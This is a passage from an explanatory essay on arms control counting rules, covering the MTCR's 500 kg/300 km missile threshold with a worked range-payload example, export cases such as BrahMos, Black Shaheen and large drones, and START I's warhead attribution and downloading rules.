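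A brochure is a poor guide to a missile's capability because it usually gives the range for only one payload. The seller chooses that payload and has a commercial reason to choose one that keeps the missile out of Category I. Even if the seller chooses honestly, the buyer can use a different payload after delivery.

The trade-off rule does not specify how much rebuilding to allow for when judging a missile's inherent capability. Replacing some fuel with a heavier warhead is plainly a trade-off, but if the buyer would have to redesign the wings and cut a new payload bay, officials could reasonably call the result a different missile.

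### A worked example

A hypothetical cruise missile weighs 1,500 kg at the start of its flight, including 400 kg of fuel and 400 kg of payload. Its maker advertises a range of 500 km. The missile falls under Item 19 if judged by its advertised range, because that range is more than 300 km and the payload is less than 500 kg.

Engineers can estimate how its range changes with its load from the Breguet range equation, which applies to aircraft in steady cruising flight:

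R = K ln(start mass / end mass)

R is the range, and ln is the natural logarithm. K is a distance that depends on the missile's speed, its engine's fuel consumption and the efficiency of its wings. The logarithm appears because a lighter missile needs less fuel for each kilometre. When the missile weighs m kilograms, burning a kilogram of fuel carries it about K/m kilometres, and adding up these distances over the whole flight gives the equation.

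The advertised figures are enough to find K. After burning all its fuel, the missile weighs 1,100 kg, so:

K = 500 / ln(1,500 / 1,100) = 500 / 0.3102 ≈ 1,612 km

Now replace 100 kg of fuel with 100 kg of payload. The missile still weighs 1,500 kg at the start, but it has only 300 kg of fuel to burn and weighs 1,200 kg at the end:

R = 1,612 × ln(1,500 / 1,200) = 1,612 × 0.2231 ≈ 360 km

It can carry 500 kg for about 360 km, which puts it in Category I. The table gives the results for other loads.

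| Payload (kg) | Fuel (kg) | End mass (kg) | Range (km) | At least 500 kg and 300 km? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 1,100 | 500 | No |
| 450 | 350 | 1,150 | 428 | No |
| 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 360 | Yes |
| 545 | 255 | 1,245 | 300 | Yes |
| 600 | 200 | 1,300 | 231 | No |

A single qualifying combination of range and payload puts the missile in Category I. The result depends heavily on the advertised range. With the same masses, a missile that carried 400 kg for 417 km could carry 500 kg for exactly 300 km. One advertised as carrying 400 kg for 410 km could carry 500 kg for only 295 km and would stay in Category II. A designer who knew the rule could therefore design a missile to fall just below the threshold.

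The calculation assumes that K stays the same throughout the flight and for every load, although a real missile's efficiency varies with its weight, speed and altitude. It ignores the fuel needed for launch, climbing and manoeuvres, and any fuel that the engine cannot draw from the tank. It also assumes that the heavier payload fits inside the missile and does not upset its balance. A licensing official would need the manufacturer's engineering data to check these points.

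The example also keeps the starting mass at 1,500 kg. If the missile could take off 100 kg heavier, the buyer could add the payload without removing any fuel. The starting mass would be 1,600 kg, the end mass 1,200 kg and the range about 464 km. The equation does not apply to ballistic missiles, because they coast for most of their flight.

### Why the line covers space launchers

Category I explicitly covers space launch vehicles as well as ballistic missiles. The 1993 guidelines added that members would exercise particular restraint over Category I transfers "regardless of their purpose".

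The technical reason is that a space launcher has to give its payload much more speed than a 300 km missile does. By the simple formula for a projectile's range, a payload needs a speed of about 1.7 km per second to travel 300 km. To stay in a low orbit, it needs about 7.8 km per second, which takes some twenty times as much energy per kilogram. Even a launcher that can put only a small satellite into orbit could therefore probably carry 500 kg a few hundred kilometres.

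Some launchers are converted missiles. Ozga describes the Russian Start rocket, which was based on the SS-25 ICBM and could place 600 kg in a polar orbit 700 km up. When a Russian company offered to sell the system in 1993, officials close to the regime worried that a sale would violate the guidelines.

Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all the other founding governments to accept controls on launchers. They would have to regulate civilian goods as well as munitions, and they risked damaging their relations with developing countries and their own joint space ventures.

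Many governments outside the regime thought the threshold obstructed civil programmes. India, the most prominent critic, called the regime discriminatory and an impediment to the economic progress of developing states. Others saw it as a way to protect the space industries of rich countries. A country that wants to launch its own weather satellites needs a rocket far above the threshold, and the presumption of refusal applies to that rocket even if the country's plans are peaceful.

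Officials replied that the guidelines were not meant to impede space programmes. The White House's *Statement by the Assistant to the President for Press Relations* (1987) promised that the United States would keep encouraging peaceful cooperation in space if it was fully consistent with American nonproliferation policy. But the guidelines protected space programmes only "as long as such programs could not contribute" to delivering nuclear weapons. Almost any programme to build an orbital launcher could contribute, so this exception offers little to a country that wants to build one.

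A better defence of controlling civil launchers is that governments cannot rely on a buyer's stated purpose. Argentina said that its Condor II rocket, with a projected range of 800–1,000 km, was for launching civilian satellites. According to Bowen, American intelligence revealed in July 1988 that the project's ultimate goal was to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. An exemption for civil launchers would have given the project's suppliers an easy justification.

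Critics could point to a 1995 American intelligence estimate, which judged that converting a space launcher into an ICBM would be roughly as hard as developing one from scratch. Congress's General Accounting Office later faulted the estimate for presenting critical assumptions as fact-based judgments. The comparison also has limited relevance to the MTCR, whose range threshold is 300 km. A warhead that travels a few hundred kilometres reenters the atmosphere much more slowly than one from an ICBM, so converting a launcher into a shorter-range missile should be easier.

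The regime's members sometimes compromised on a civil project instead of refusing or approving it outright. Russia had agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquefied gases, and the technology to make them. In July 1993, under American pressure, Russia agreed to supply only finished engines, so India could still use them to launch satellites but would not learn from Russia how to build more. The following month, the Indian prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that India would not give up its right to acquire missile and space technology. Indian officials were reportedly considering building their own engine.

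## How exporters and governments responded to the missile threshold

Once the suppliers had agreed on 300 km and 500 kg, manufacturers could design export missiles to fall just below both figures. Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, advertises one such missile in *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, with a maximum range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The Russian army's version has a range of 400–500 km and a payload of 480–700 kg, according to *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)*, an entry in the missile database of CSIS, a Washington think tank.

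The extra 20 kg of payload hardly matters, because it is about half a percent of the export Iskander's launch weight of 3,800 kg. The gap in range is also small, since by the simple projectile formula, going from 280 km to 300 km takes only 3.5 percent more speed. Whether the missile belongs in Category I depends more on how the designers shortened its range. If they removed propellant, it may be unable to carry 500 kg for 300 km, but if they only changed the guidance software, it has the same inherent capability as the Russian army's version and belongs in Category I. The weights do not show which change they made, since CSIS gives 3,800–4,020 kg for the whole Iskander family and the export model is at the low end.

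The BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that Russia and India began developing together in 1998, is better documented. The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* explains that the partners held its range to 290 km because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Gormley and Speier, 2003) puts its payload at 200 kg, and the defence publisher Janes gives 200–300 kg. A missile with such a light payload would probably have stayed out of Category I even with a somewhat longer range. Keeping the range below 300 km also kept it out of Item 19, the Category II entry for lighter long-range systems.

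India joined the regime in June 2016. Later that year Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend the BrahMos missile's range, which The Hindu's sources expected to exceed 600 km after "slight re-engineering". On 11 March 2017 India tested a version that flew beyond 400 km, according to CSIS's *Extended Range BrahMos Cruise Missile Test Launched*. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* reports that the modifications included new software and smaller propulsion components. The manufacturer's chief executive said in Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon* that the company would also convert existing missiles.

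So the partners had chosen the 290 km range, and they could reverse that choice within nine months. The 900 km in the Naval News headline is less certain, because it comes from the length of a no-fly zone that India announced for a later test, and such zones normally include a safety margin. Years earlier, a Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, had told an Indian news agency that Moscow was "not keen" on selling the BrahMos to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range. Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011) quotes his remarks.

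### China's M-11

In the early 1990s the United States and China disagreed over whether to judge a missile by its advertised figures. China had promised to follow the regime's guidelines without joining it. According to the Arms Control Today article *Suspected Chinese missile sale overshadows US trade visit*, the State Department was investigating reports that China had delivered 24 M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan. In August 1993 the United States sanctioned Chinese and Pakistani entities, but only for trading Category II items related to the M-11, not for the missiles themselves. US law required such sanctions when the items contributed to a Category I missile in a non-member country, so American officials must have placed the M-11 in Category I.

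On 4 October 1994 the United States agreed to lift the sanctions on China, and China agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains that a missile was covered if it could generate enough energy to do this, regardless of the range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised. Under this definition, the M-11's advertised range and payload, which the fact sheet does not give, would not have determined whether it was covered.

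Warren Christopher, the US secretary of state, described the rule more broadly, saying it also covered any missile that could meet the threshold after modification (Scherr, 1994, *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*). A missile that needs new software and smaller engine parts to meet the threshold would be covered under Christopher's description but not under the narrower one.

China had accepted an outright ban, which was stricter than the members' own presumption of refusal. But this was a bilateral promise by a non-member, so it did not change the regime's text, and it did not cover missiles launched from aircraft or ships. In November 2000 China issued another pledge, on ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* notes that this pledge used the same 500 kg and 300 km thresholds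 without mentioning the regime. In return, the United States agreed not to pursue sanctions against China for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. This was China's third such pledge in eight years, so agreement on the numbers had evidently not settled the dispute over exports.

### The Black Shaheen sale

France, Britain and the United States, all founding members of the regime, calculated different ranges for the same missile. In 1998 France announced that it would sell the United Arab Emirates the Black Shaheen, an export version of the Anglo-French Storm Shadow cruise missile. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* lists a stated range of 290 km and a certified payload of less than 500 kg. The French and British governments calculated the range at sea level and got less than 300 km, while the Americans calculated it at altitude and got more than 400 km, according to the Center for Arms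 Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* (2020).

A jet-powered missile burns less fuel per kilometre in the thin air at high altitude. Gormley (2002), a specialist in cruise missiles, told a US Senate subcommittee that such a missile can fly part of its route at high altitude and then descend to avoid radar. A range calculated for low-level flight therefore understates how far the missile can go. Gormley added that the existing rules had been "written primarily with ballistic missiles in mind", whose maximum range is easier to calculate.

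Britain had earlier been stricter with one of its own companies. FlightGlobal reported that it blocked GEC-Marconi from entering a missile in an Emirati competition because the range was close to 300 km, and relented when the company redesigned the missile with a shorter range. For the Black Shaheen, a British minister told Parliament in January 1999 that the government expected to license the export of sub-assemblies to France, subject to "suitable technical safeguards" (Hansard, 1999). The manufacturer reportedly also reduced the Black Shaheen's fuel load.

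When Gormley testified in February 2002, the members had tried and failed to agree on a method for calculating range. They succeeded that September at a meeting in Warsaw. According to Arms Control Today's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes* (2002), they added definitions of range and payload to the Annex, including the rule that officials must assume the most fuel-efficient flight profile. Every member adopted the change, which settled the question of altitude in favour of the American method. It came too late to stop the sale, and the Emirates received their missiles in 2003.

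The new definition did not prevent a similar sale either, since it could establish a missile's category but left the decision to sell with the seller. Jeffrey Lewis pieced together press reports and company statements indicating that Britain agreed in about 2009 to supply Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia, and was surprised to hear so little American protest. His follow-up, *More Saudi/Storm Shadow/MTCR*, collected estimates of the missile's range. The manufacturer would say only that it exceeded 250 km, a French Senate document gave a maximum of 400 km, and US Air Force intelligence put it at 480 km. Lewis thought it largely settled that Storm Shadow was in Category I, but that the status of the Black Shaheen was still contested.

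### South Korea's changing limits

The United States also used range and payload limits to restrict the missiles an ally built. In 1979 it obtained limits on South Korean ballistic missiles in return for technical help, because it wanted to prevent South Korea from acquiring a nuclear force. The text of the agreement was still classified when the two governments ended it in 2021, so the figures below come from official statements and press reports. *Solid Ambitions* (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), *South Korea Extends Missile Range* (Davenport, 2012), *RoK Missile Rationale Roulette* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) and *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) cover different stages of the arrangement.

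| Date | Limit on ballistic missiles | Related change |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | US technical help |
| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | South Korea joins the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or up to 1,000 kg at 550 km or less | Payload limit for drones reportedly rises from 500 to 2,500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km with any payload | None |
| 2020 | 800 km with any payload | Restrictions on solid fuel for space launchers end |
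| 2021 | No limit | Guidelines end |

South Korea's 2001 limits matched the regime's main threshold, although the regime covers only exports. According to Davenport, the United States made a practice of asking non-nuclear states that joined after 1993 to observe the same limits at home. South Korea then asked for higher limits as North Korea's arsenal grew. The 2012 revision followed two North Korean attacks in 2010, the sinking of a South Korean warship and the shelling of an island.

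In 2012, South Korea reportedly began by demanding a range of 1,000 km. Arms Control Wonk observed that the difference between 800 and 1,000 km determined whether a missile could reach Beijing or Tokyo, but that reducing the payload to 400 kg would probably bring both cities within range of a missile that met the 800 km limit.

This weakness became much larger in 2017, when Donald Trump and Moon Jae-in removed the payload limit. South Korea later tested the Hyunmoo-4, which has a range of 800 km with a reported payload of 2,000 kg. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that it would fly more than 1,000 km with half that payload. The South Korean limit evidently applied to the missile with its standard warhead and had no trade-off rule like the MTCR's, so South Korea could build a more powerful missile if it fitted a heavier warhead.

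A State Department official told Davenport that the 2012 change did not affect South Korea's export commitments. This is correct, but the change was still an exception to American practice for new members. Michael Elleman, a former UN missile inspector in Iraq, called the damage to the regime "troublesome" but warned against overestimating it.

### How a missile rule came to cover large drones

The regime classes drones and cruise missiles as unmanned aircraft and applies the same threshold to both. When Gormley and Speier wrote in 2003, a recent study had counted more than 600 types of drone made in at least 40 countries, and nearly 80 percent of them could fly more than 300 km one way. Range therefore kept relatively few out of Category I. Most must have fallen outside it because they could not carry 500 kg, and Gormley and Speier warned that drones were growing large enough to carry that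 much too.

Large American surveillance and attack drones, such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, crossed the missile threshold. Their export became subject to the same strong presumption of refusal as the export of ballistic missiles, while crewed fighters remained exempt.

In March 2018 the United States proposed to the other members that they treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II. Cruise missiles would have stayed in Category I at any speed. According to Ford, five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries discussed the proposal. The members can amend the controls only by consensus, and some would not agree.

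On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the 800 km/h line as national policy. Its legal reasoning was that slower drones remained in Category I, but the United States had decided in advance to overcome the presumption of refusal for a selected group of them. Officials would still review each sale and refuse to transfer production facilities.

Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 28 of January 2025 allowed more flexibility for Category I exports to certain countries. It too excluded production facilities, according to the Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*.

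On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) calls the decision unilateral and cites a Reuters report that it would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. Tom Karako, a missile specialist, understood the decision to cover all drones regardless of speed. In a discussion published as CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), he stressed that fighter exports still face many conditions, including on human rights and the protection of technology.

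The Commerce Department then issued two rules in 2026, mostly about civil drones. The January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets companies export certain drones with a range of 300 km or more to a group of allies and partners without an individual licence, provided the drones cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km. Previously, companies typically needed a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The department expected the rule to reduce the number of licence applications by only about 30 a year.

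The August rule relaxed a separate set of national security controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, raised the flight time at which these controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped a test of how well a drone flies in gusts. Missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, as the law firm Steptoe points out. A drone that cruises at 100 km/h covers 300 km in three hours, so it reaches both limits at about the same time. A faster drone can reach the range limit well before the time limit.

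All five changes, from 2020 to August 2026, apply only to American exports. None amended the guidelines or the Annex, under which a drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km is still in Category I.

### Arguments over the American reinterpretation

Ford argued that the 1987 threshold was out of date for drones because many slow aircraft could carry 500 kg for 300 km but posed little threat as a means of delivering nuclear weapons. Refusing to sell them, he argued, left the market to countries outside the regime, which were less careful about their customers. The Washington Institute lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq among the American partners that have bought Chinese drones. These sales are good evidence that American refusals did not keep such aircraft out of the Middle East.

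Karako went further and questioned the purpose of the restrictions. Accurate guidance has made missiles and drones useful with ordinary explosives, and the United States now wants its allies to have more of them.

Critics worried most that other suppliers would follow the American example and sidestep the guidelines themselves, a concern Kimball (2020) reported in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The history of the Black Shaheen supports this concern, since a contested sale to one Gulf state preceded a similar sale to another. That history also makes the American position awkward, because Washington had objected when France and Britain interpreted the rule as permitting a sale. In 2020 it did the same, though it announced its interpretation openly and had first tried to change the text.

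Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, doubted that the 2020 policy would lead to many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones outside Category I. The Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9s suggests that demand for large drones was greater than Stohl expected. It also supports Senator Bob Menendez's warning that the policy would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Kimball noted that Saudi and Emirati air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen.

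Ford's argument is also limited to nuclear delivery, although the regime's purpose has included chemical and biological weapons since 1993. A slow drone is well suited to spreading a biological agent because it can release it steadily along a line. Gormley and Speier estimated that cruise missiles and drones could enlarge the lethal area of a biological attack at least tenfold compared with a ballistic missile. Low speed can also help an attacker, since some radars filter out slow aircraft near the ground. A cut-off at 800 km/h does not address this danger. American policy still requires officials to refuse a sale if they think the buyer intends to deliver such weapons, but this relies on their judgment of the buyer's intentions.

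### Did the regime slow missile programmes?

Nobody can observe which exports suppliers would have approved without the regime, so much of the evidence comes from the judgments of people who worked on it or studied it. Ford, who as a serving official had reason to speak well of the regime, believed that members had shown much more restraint than they otherwise would have. Ford attributed the worst missile proliferation to Chinese suppliers and to non-members such as North Korea and Iran. Karako had suggested that the United States should perhaps leave the regime, but still credited it with raising the cost of some missile programmes and reversing others. Karako also said that it was the basis for deciding in 2004 which missiles Libya could keep.

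Gormley's comparison is more informative because it covers two kinds of weapon under the same threshold. In 2002 Gormley judged the regime much more effective against ballistic missiles than against cruise missiles and drones. Members broadly agreed on restricting ballistic missiles but not the others, and buyers could get many cruise missile parts from the civilian aircraft industry. If this is right, agreement among suppliers and their control of the necessary parts contributed more to the regime's effect than the numerical threshold did.

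Some programmes did change. Argentina suspended the Condor II and joined the regime, though it was also under direct American pressure. GEC-Marconi shortened its missile's range to satisfy the British government. Russia and India kept the BrahMos's range at 290 km until India joined the regime. This is the clearest case of the threshold limiting a missile that its makers could have built to fly farther.

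Kari Bingen, a colleague of Karako's, argued that the restrictions led South Korea to rely on Russia for space technology, even though Russia was a member of the regime.

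## Attributing warheads that cannot be seen

Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its design, but the design does not show how many warheads a particular missile is carrying. The START I negotiators therefore used an attribution rule, under which every deployed missile counted as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type.

A warhead was a unit of account, according to the US commentary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the drafters reserved the term "reentry vehicle" for the physical object. Each reentry vehicle counted as one warhead, but a missile could count as carrying more warheads than it had reentry vehicles.

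Once the parties had agreed how many warheads to count for each type of missile, either could work out the other's total by counting launchers and multiplying. In January 2009, for example, Russia had 104 SS-18 missiles, each counted as ten warheads, for a total of 1,040.

### Flight tests as evidence

The method developed from SALT II, whose negotiators had to decide which launchers to count under the ceilings for MIRVs. Under the agreed statements in the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a missile counted as equipped with MIRVs if its owner had ever flight-tested that type with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner had also tested it with a single warhead. The Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 both ways, so all their launchers counted, including any that held single-warhead versions.

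The negotiators applied the same reasoning to launchers. If one launcher had launched a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of MIRVed missiles. So did every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The negotiators did not explain why in the treaty, but probably some launchers there held single-warhead missiles and looked too much like the others for satellites to tell them apart.

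Flight tests were good evidence because the other side could observe them with radar and intercept the missile's radio signals. A country was also unlikely to rely on an arrangement of warheads it had never tested.

But a country could have tried to hide what it was testing. A missile with MIRVs has a small manoeuvring stage that turns to aim each reentry vehicle, releases it and moves on to the next target. Engineers could rehearse ten releases with only three reentry vehicles on board. SALT II therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". START I also counted these manoeuvres, adding them to the actual releases. If a missile released three reentry vehicles and then made the release manoeuvre four more times without releasing anything, it counted as tested with seven. Manoeuvres to release decoys did not count, provided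 they differed from those for releasing reentry vehicles.

SALT II had two further rules against hidden capacity. Neither side could fit an existing type of multiple-warhead ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest it had already tested on that type, since lighter ones would leave room for more. If an existing single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its reentry vehicle, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight.

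### The agreed numbers for existing missiles

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev settled most of START's numbers at their Washington summit in December 1987. Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987) listed how many warheads the two sides assumed each existing missile carried. A second joint statement six months later (Reagan Library, 1988) confirmed that these numbers would be the counting rule.

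The numbers went into the treaty's data exchange, a memorandum in which each country listed its forces. Either side could challenge most of the other's entries. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the initial warhead numbers for existing missiles were an exception because the parties had formally agreed on them.

The table's first column of figures gives the largest number of reentry vehicles that SALT II recorded in tests of each missile type, with a dash where it listed none. The last column gives warheads per missile, calculated from the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009).

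| Missile | Most tested, SALT II | START number, 1987 | START number, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman II | – | 1 | None deployed |
| US Minuteman III | 7 | 3 | 3 or fewer |
| US Peacekeeper | – | 10 | None deployed |
| US Poseidon | 14 | 10 | None deployed |
| US Trident I | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| US Trident II | – | 8 | 8 |
| Soviet SS-17 | 4 | 4 | None deployed |
| Soviet SS-18 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Soviet SS-19 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
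| Soviet SS-24 | – | 10 | None deployed |
| Soviet SS-25 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Soviet SS-N-18 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Soviet SS-N-20 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Soviet SS-N-23 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Soviet SS-11, SS-13, SS-N-6, SS-N-8, SS-N-17 | – | 1 | None deployed |

According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of warheads START attributed to a missile was in most cases the maximum tested. This is true of the Soviet missiles that SALT II listed, but not of the Minuteman III or the Poseidon. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three, and in SALT II it promised not to. The United States had 500 Minuteman IIIs and 192 Poseidons in September 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Counting them by the tested numbers would have added 2,768 warheads to the U.S. total.

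The negotiators also made an exception for the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but these could not be aimed at separate targets, so each missile counted as carrying one warhead. A new missile of the same design would have counted as carrying three.

### New missiles and the 40 percent rule

The parties could not list numbers for missiles that did not exist yet, so Article III of the State Department's *START Treaty* counted each new type as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it. On its own, this rule would have given countries an incentive to test a big missile with only two reentry vehicles and leave room for several more.

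The negotiators therefore added a minimum:

minimum number = 0.40 × throw-weight / weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type

The result is rounded down to a whole number. The US commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kg, whose lightest reentry vehicle weighs 100 kg:

0.40 × 1,100 / 100 = 4.4, so at least 4

If the country had tested this missile with two reentry vehicles, it would still count as four. If it had tested seven, it would count as seven. (Read literally, an exact result of 4 would give a minimum of 3, because the treaty uses the nearest integer "smaller than the result".)

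The 40 percent figure was a compromise. On modern missiles, reentry vehicles take up roughly half of the throw-weight, and fuel, guidance equipment and the release mechanism take up the rest. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient, and it did not want them counted as carrying more warheads than they could. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would have counted as carrying at least five warheads.

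The rule also covered new missiles with a single reentry vehicle. If a missile had a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and one 100 kg reentry vehicle, the calculation would give 4.8, and the missile would count as four warheads. To count as one, it would need a reentry vehicle of at least 240 kg.

A country could lower the minimum by testing only heavy reentry vehicles. With 250 kg reentry vehicles, the missile in the official example would have a minimum of one. But neither side could produce, test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number, or raise that number later. To use the spare room, the country would have had to break the treaty and rely on an arrangement it had never tested on that missile.

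Russia's Bulava submarine-launched missile, listed as the RSM-56, counts as six warheads in the 2009 data and has a throw-weight of 1,150 kg. The 40 percent calculation would have produced a minimum of six only if the lightest reentry vehicle weighed less than about 77 kg, so the number probably came from the flight-test part of the rule.

The negotiators left a joint commission to decide whether the 40 percent rule applied to new missiles that carried their reentry vehicles in a fundamentally new way. Until the commission decided, such a missile would count as carrying the maximum number of reentry vehicles with which it had been tested. Each side could have no more than two such types.

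### The bomber discount

START counted bombers much more leniently than missiles. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but was allowed to carry up to twenty, so up to 1,500 missiles could go uncounted (150 × 10). Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight warheads but was allowed to carry up to sixteen, so up to 1,440 could go uncounted (180 × 8). The negotiators made the two allowances roughly equal, despite the different aircraft.

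Each further bomber counted as the full number of cruise missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry. The US commentary describes this as a concession to Soviet worries about undercounting. In American figures for September 1990, published by the Arms Control Association, B-52s with cruise missiles counted as 1,968 warheads, which fits 150 aircraft at ten warheads each and another 39 at twelve.

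Bombers that carried other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead each, even if they had room for sixteen or more bombs and short-range missiles.

The United States had pressed for the discount. In *New START*, Pifer (2010), a former American diplomat, gives the reasons: bombers are slower than missiles, can be recalled, and have to get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit, so they are less suited to a surprise attack. Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan on arms control, recalled in a later interview that when the Soviet marshal Sergei Akhromeyev proposed a limit of 6,000 warheads, the Americans said they could agree only if the total did not include individual bomber weapons. Rowny said Akhromeyev then suggested a compromise.

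START's rules heavily discounted bomber weapons. A chart by Mehuron in *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* lists 12,646 US strategic warheads, compared with 10,563 under START's rules in September 1990. Both totals include the same number of missile warheads, so the difference of 2,083 comes entirely from bombers. The chart lists 276 bombers with 4,436 weapons, while the START figures are consistent with 574 bombers carrying 2,353. START probably counted many aircraft in storage, but its rules still produced a much lower weapon total.

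### Taking warheads off missiles

Both countries wanted credit for removing warheads from missiles they intended to keep, a practice called "downloading". It would have been cheaper than destroying the missiles, but either country could later put the warheads back. If the United States reduced 500 Minuteman IIIs from three warheads each to one, it could later restore 1,000 warheads without building any new launchers.

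Rowny objected strongly to Soviet plans to download (remove warheads from) the SS-N-18 and SS-24. The Soviet Union proposed to cut the SS-24's load from ten warheads to five while keeping the extra weapons. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny complains that the Soviet Union was "asking us to trust them" because there was no way to verify how many warheads a missile could carry.

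The negotiators allowed downloading but restricted it in several ways:

| Subject | START I rule |
|---|---|
| Total reduction | No more than 1,250 warheads at any one time |
| Types allowed | Minuteman III for the United States, SS-N-18 for the Soviet Union, and two other existing types each |
| Limit for the other two types | 500 warheads in total, and no more than four per missile |
| Location | Different loads of one ICBM type only at different bases, and of one SLBM type only in different oceans |
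| Platform that holds the reentry vehicles | Destroyed and replaced on every downloaded Minuteman III, and on other types if they lost more than two warheads |
| Later missiles | No new type with more warheads than the lowest number assigned to a downloaded missile of the same class |

The last rule excluded the Minuteman III and the SS-N-18. It prevented a country from downloading an old missile to six warheads and then using the credit for a new missile with ten. The parties also barred any change to the number of warheads attributed to the SS-18, so the Soviet Union could not download its largest missile and keep the capacity in reserve.

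Keeping missiles with different warhead counts at separate bases made inspections more useful. If inspectors found three reentry vehicles on a missile at a base where each missile counted as carrying one warhead, they would know that something was wrong. If the base had held both kinds, the owner could have claimed that the inspectors had chosen one of the three-warhead missiles.

The requirement to destroy platforms was weaker than it looked. The negotiators never defined "reentry vehicle platform", so each country could decide what to destroy, and the other had no right to check that it had done so. If a country did obey the rule, its new platform would have fewer places for warheads, which mostly made reloading slower and more expensive.

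The SS-N-18 received special treatment. In 1987 the two sides agreed to count each missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet officials said they had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed all the seven-place platforms. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze wrote to Secretary of State James Baker that the remaining design could not carry more than three. The Americans accepted the lower number, but still counted the four missing warheads on each missile towards the Soviet Union's limit of 1,250. If the assurance proved false, any extra warheads would at least fall within a total the Americans had already agreed to tolerate.

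By January 2009 the United States was using less than half of its allowance for reducing the number of warheads attributed to its missiles. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs counted as 1,250 warheads, 400 fewer than at three each. Its 96 Trident I missiles had gone from eight warheads to six, which removed another 192 from the total. Reducing a Trident I by more than two warheads would have required a new platform.

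### Accountable and actual warheads in 2009

The American total for 1 January 2009 shows how far an attributed number can depart from the real one.

| American weapon | Number counted | Warheads each | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 or fewer | 1,250 |
| Trident I | 96 | 6 | 576 |
| Trident II | 336 | 8 | 2,688 |
| B-52 with long-range nuclear ALCMs | 94 | 10 | 940 |
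| Other B-52s, B-1s and B-2s | 122 | 1 | 122 |
| Total | 1,198 | | 5,576 |

Five weeks later, on 5 February, the United States had 2,203 deployed strategic warheads, according to *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (Kristensen, 2009). This was about 40 percent of the START figure.

The figure of 2,203 depended on the counting rule the United States had chosen for the Moscow Treaty. Kristensen (2009) explains in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* that it included both warheads on missiles and bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, but left out hundreds of warheads in storage at missile and submarine bases. Russia's definition left out all bomber weapons.

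Much of the gap came from missiles that carried fewer warheads than START attributed to them. Pifer reports that this was true of most, if not all, Trident IIs, each of which counted as eight warheads. The United States had removed more warheads than START's downloading rules allowed it to subtract from the count.

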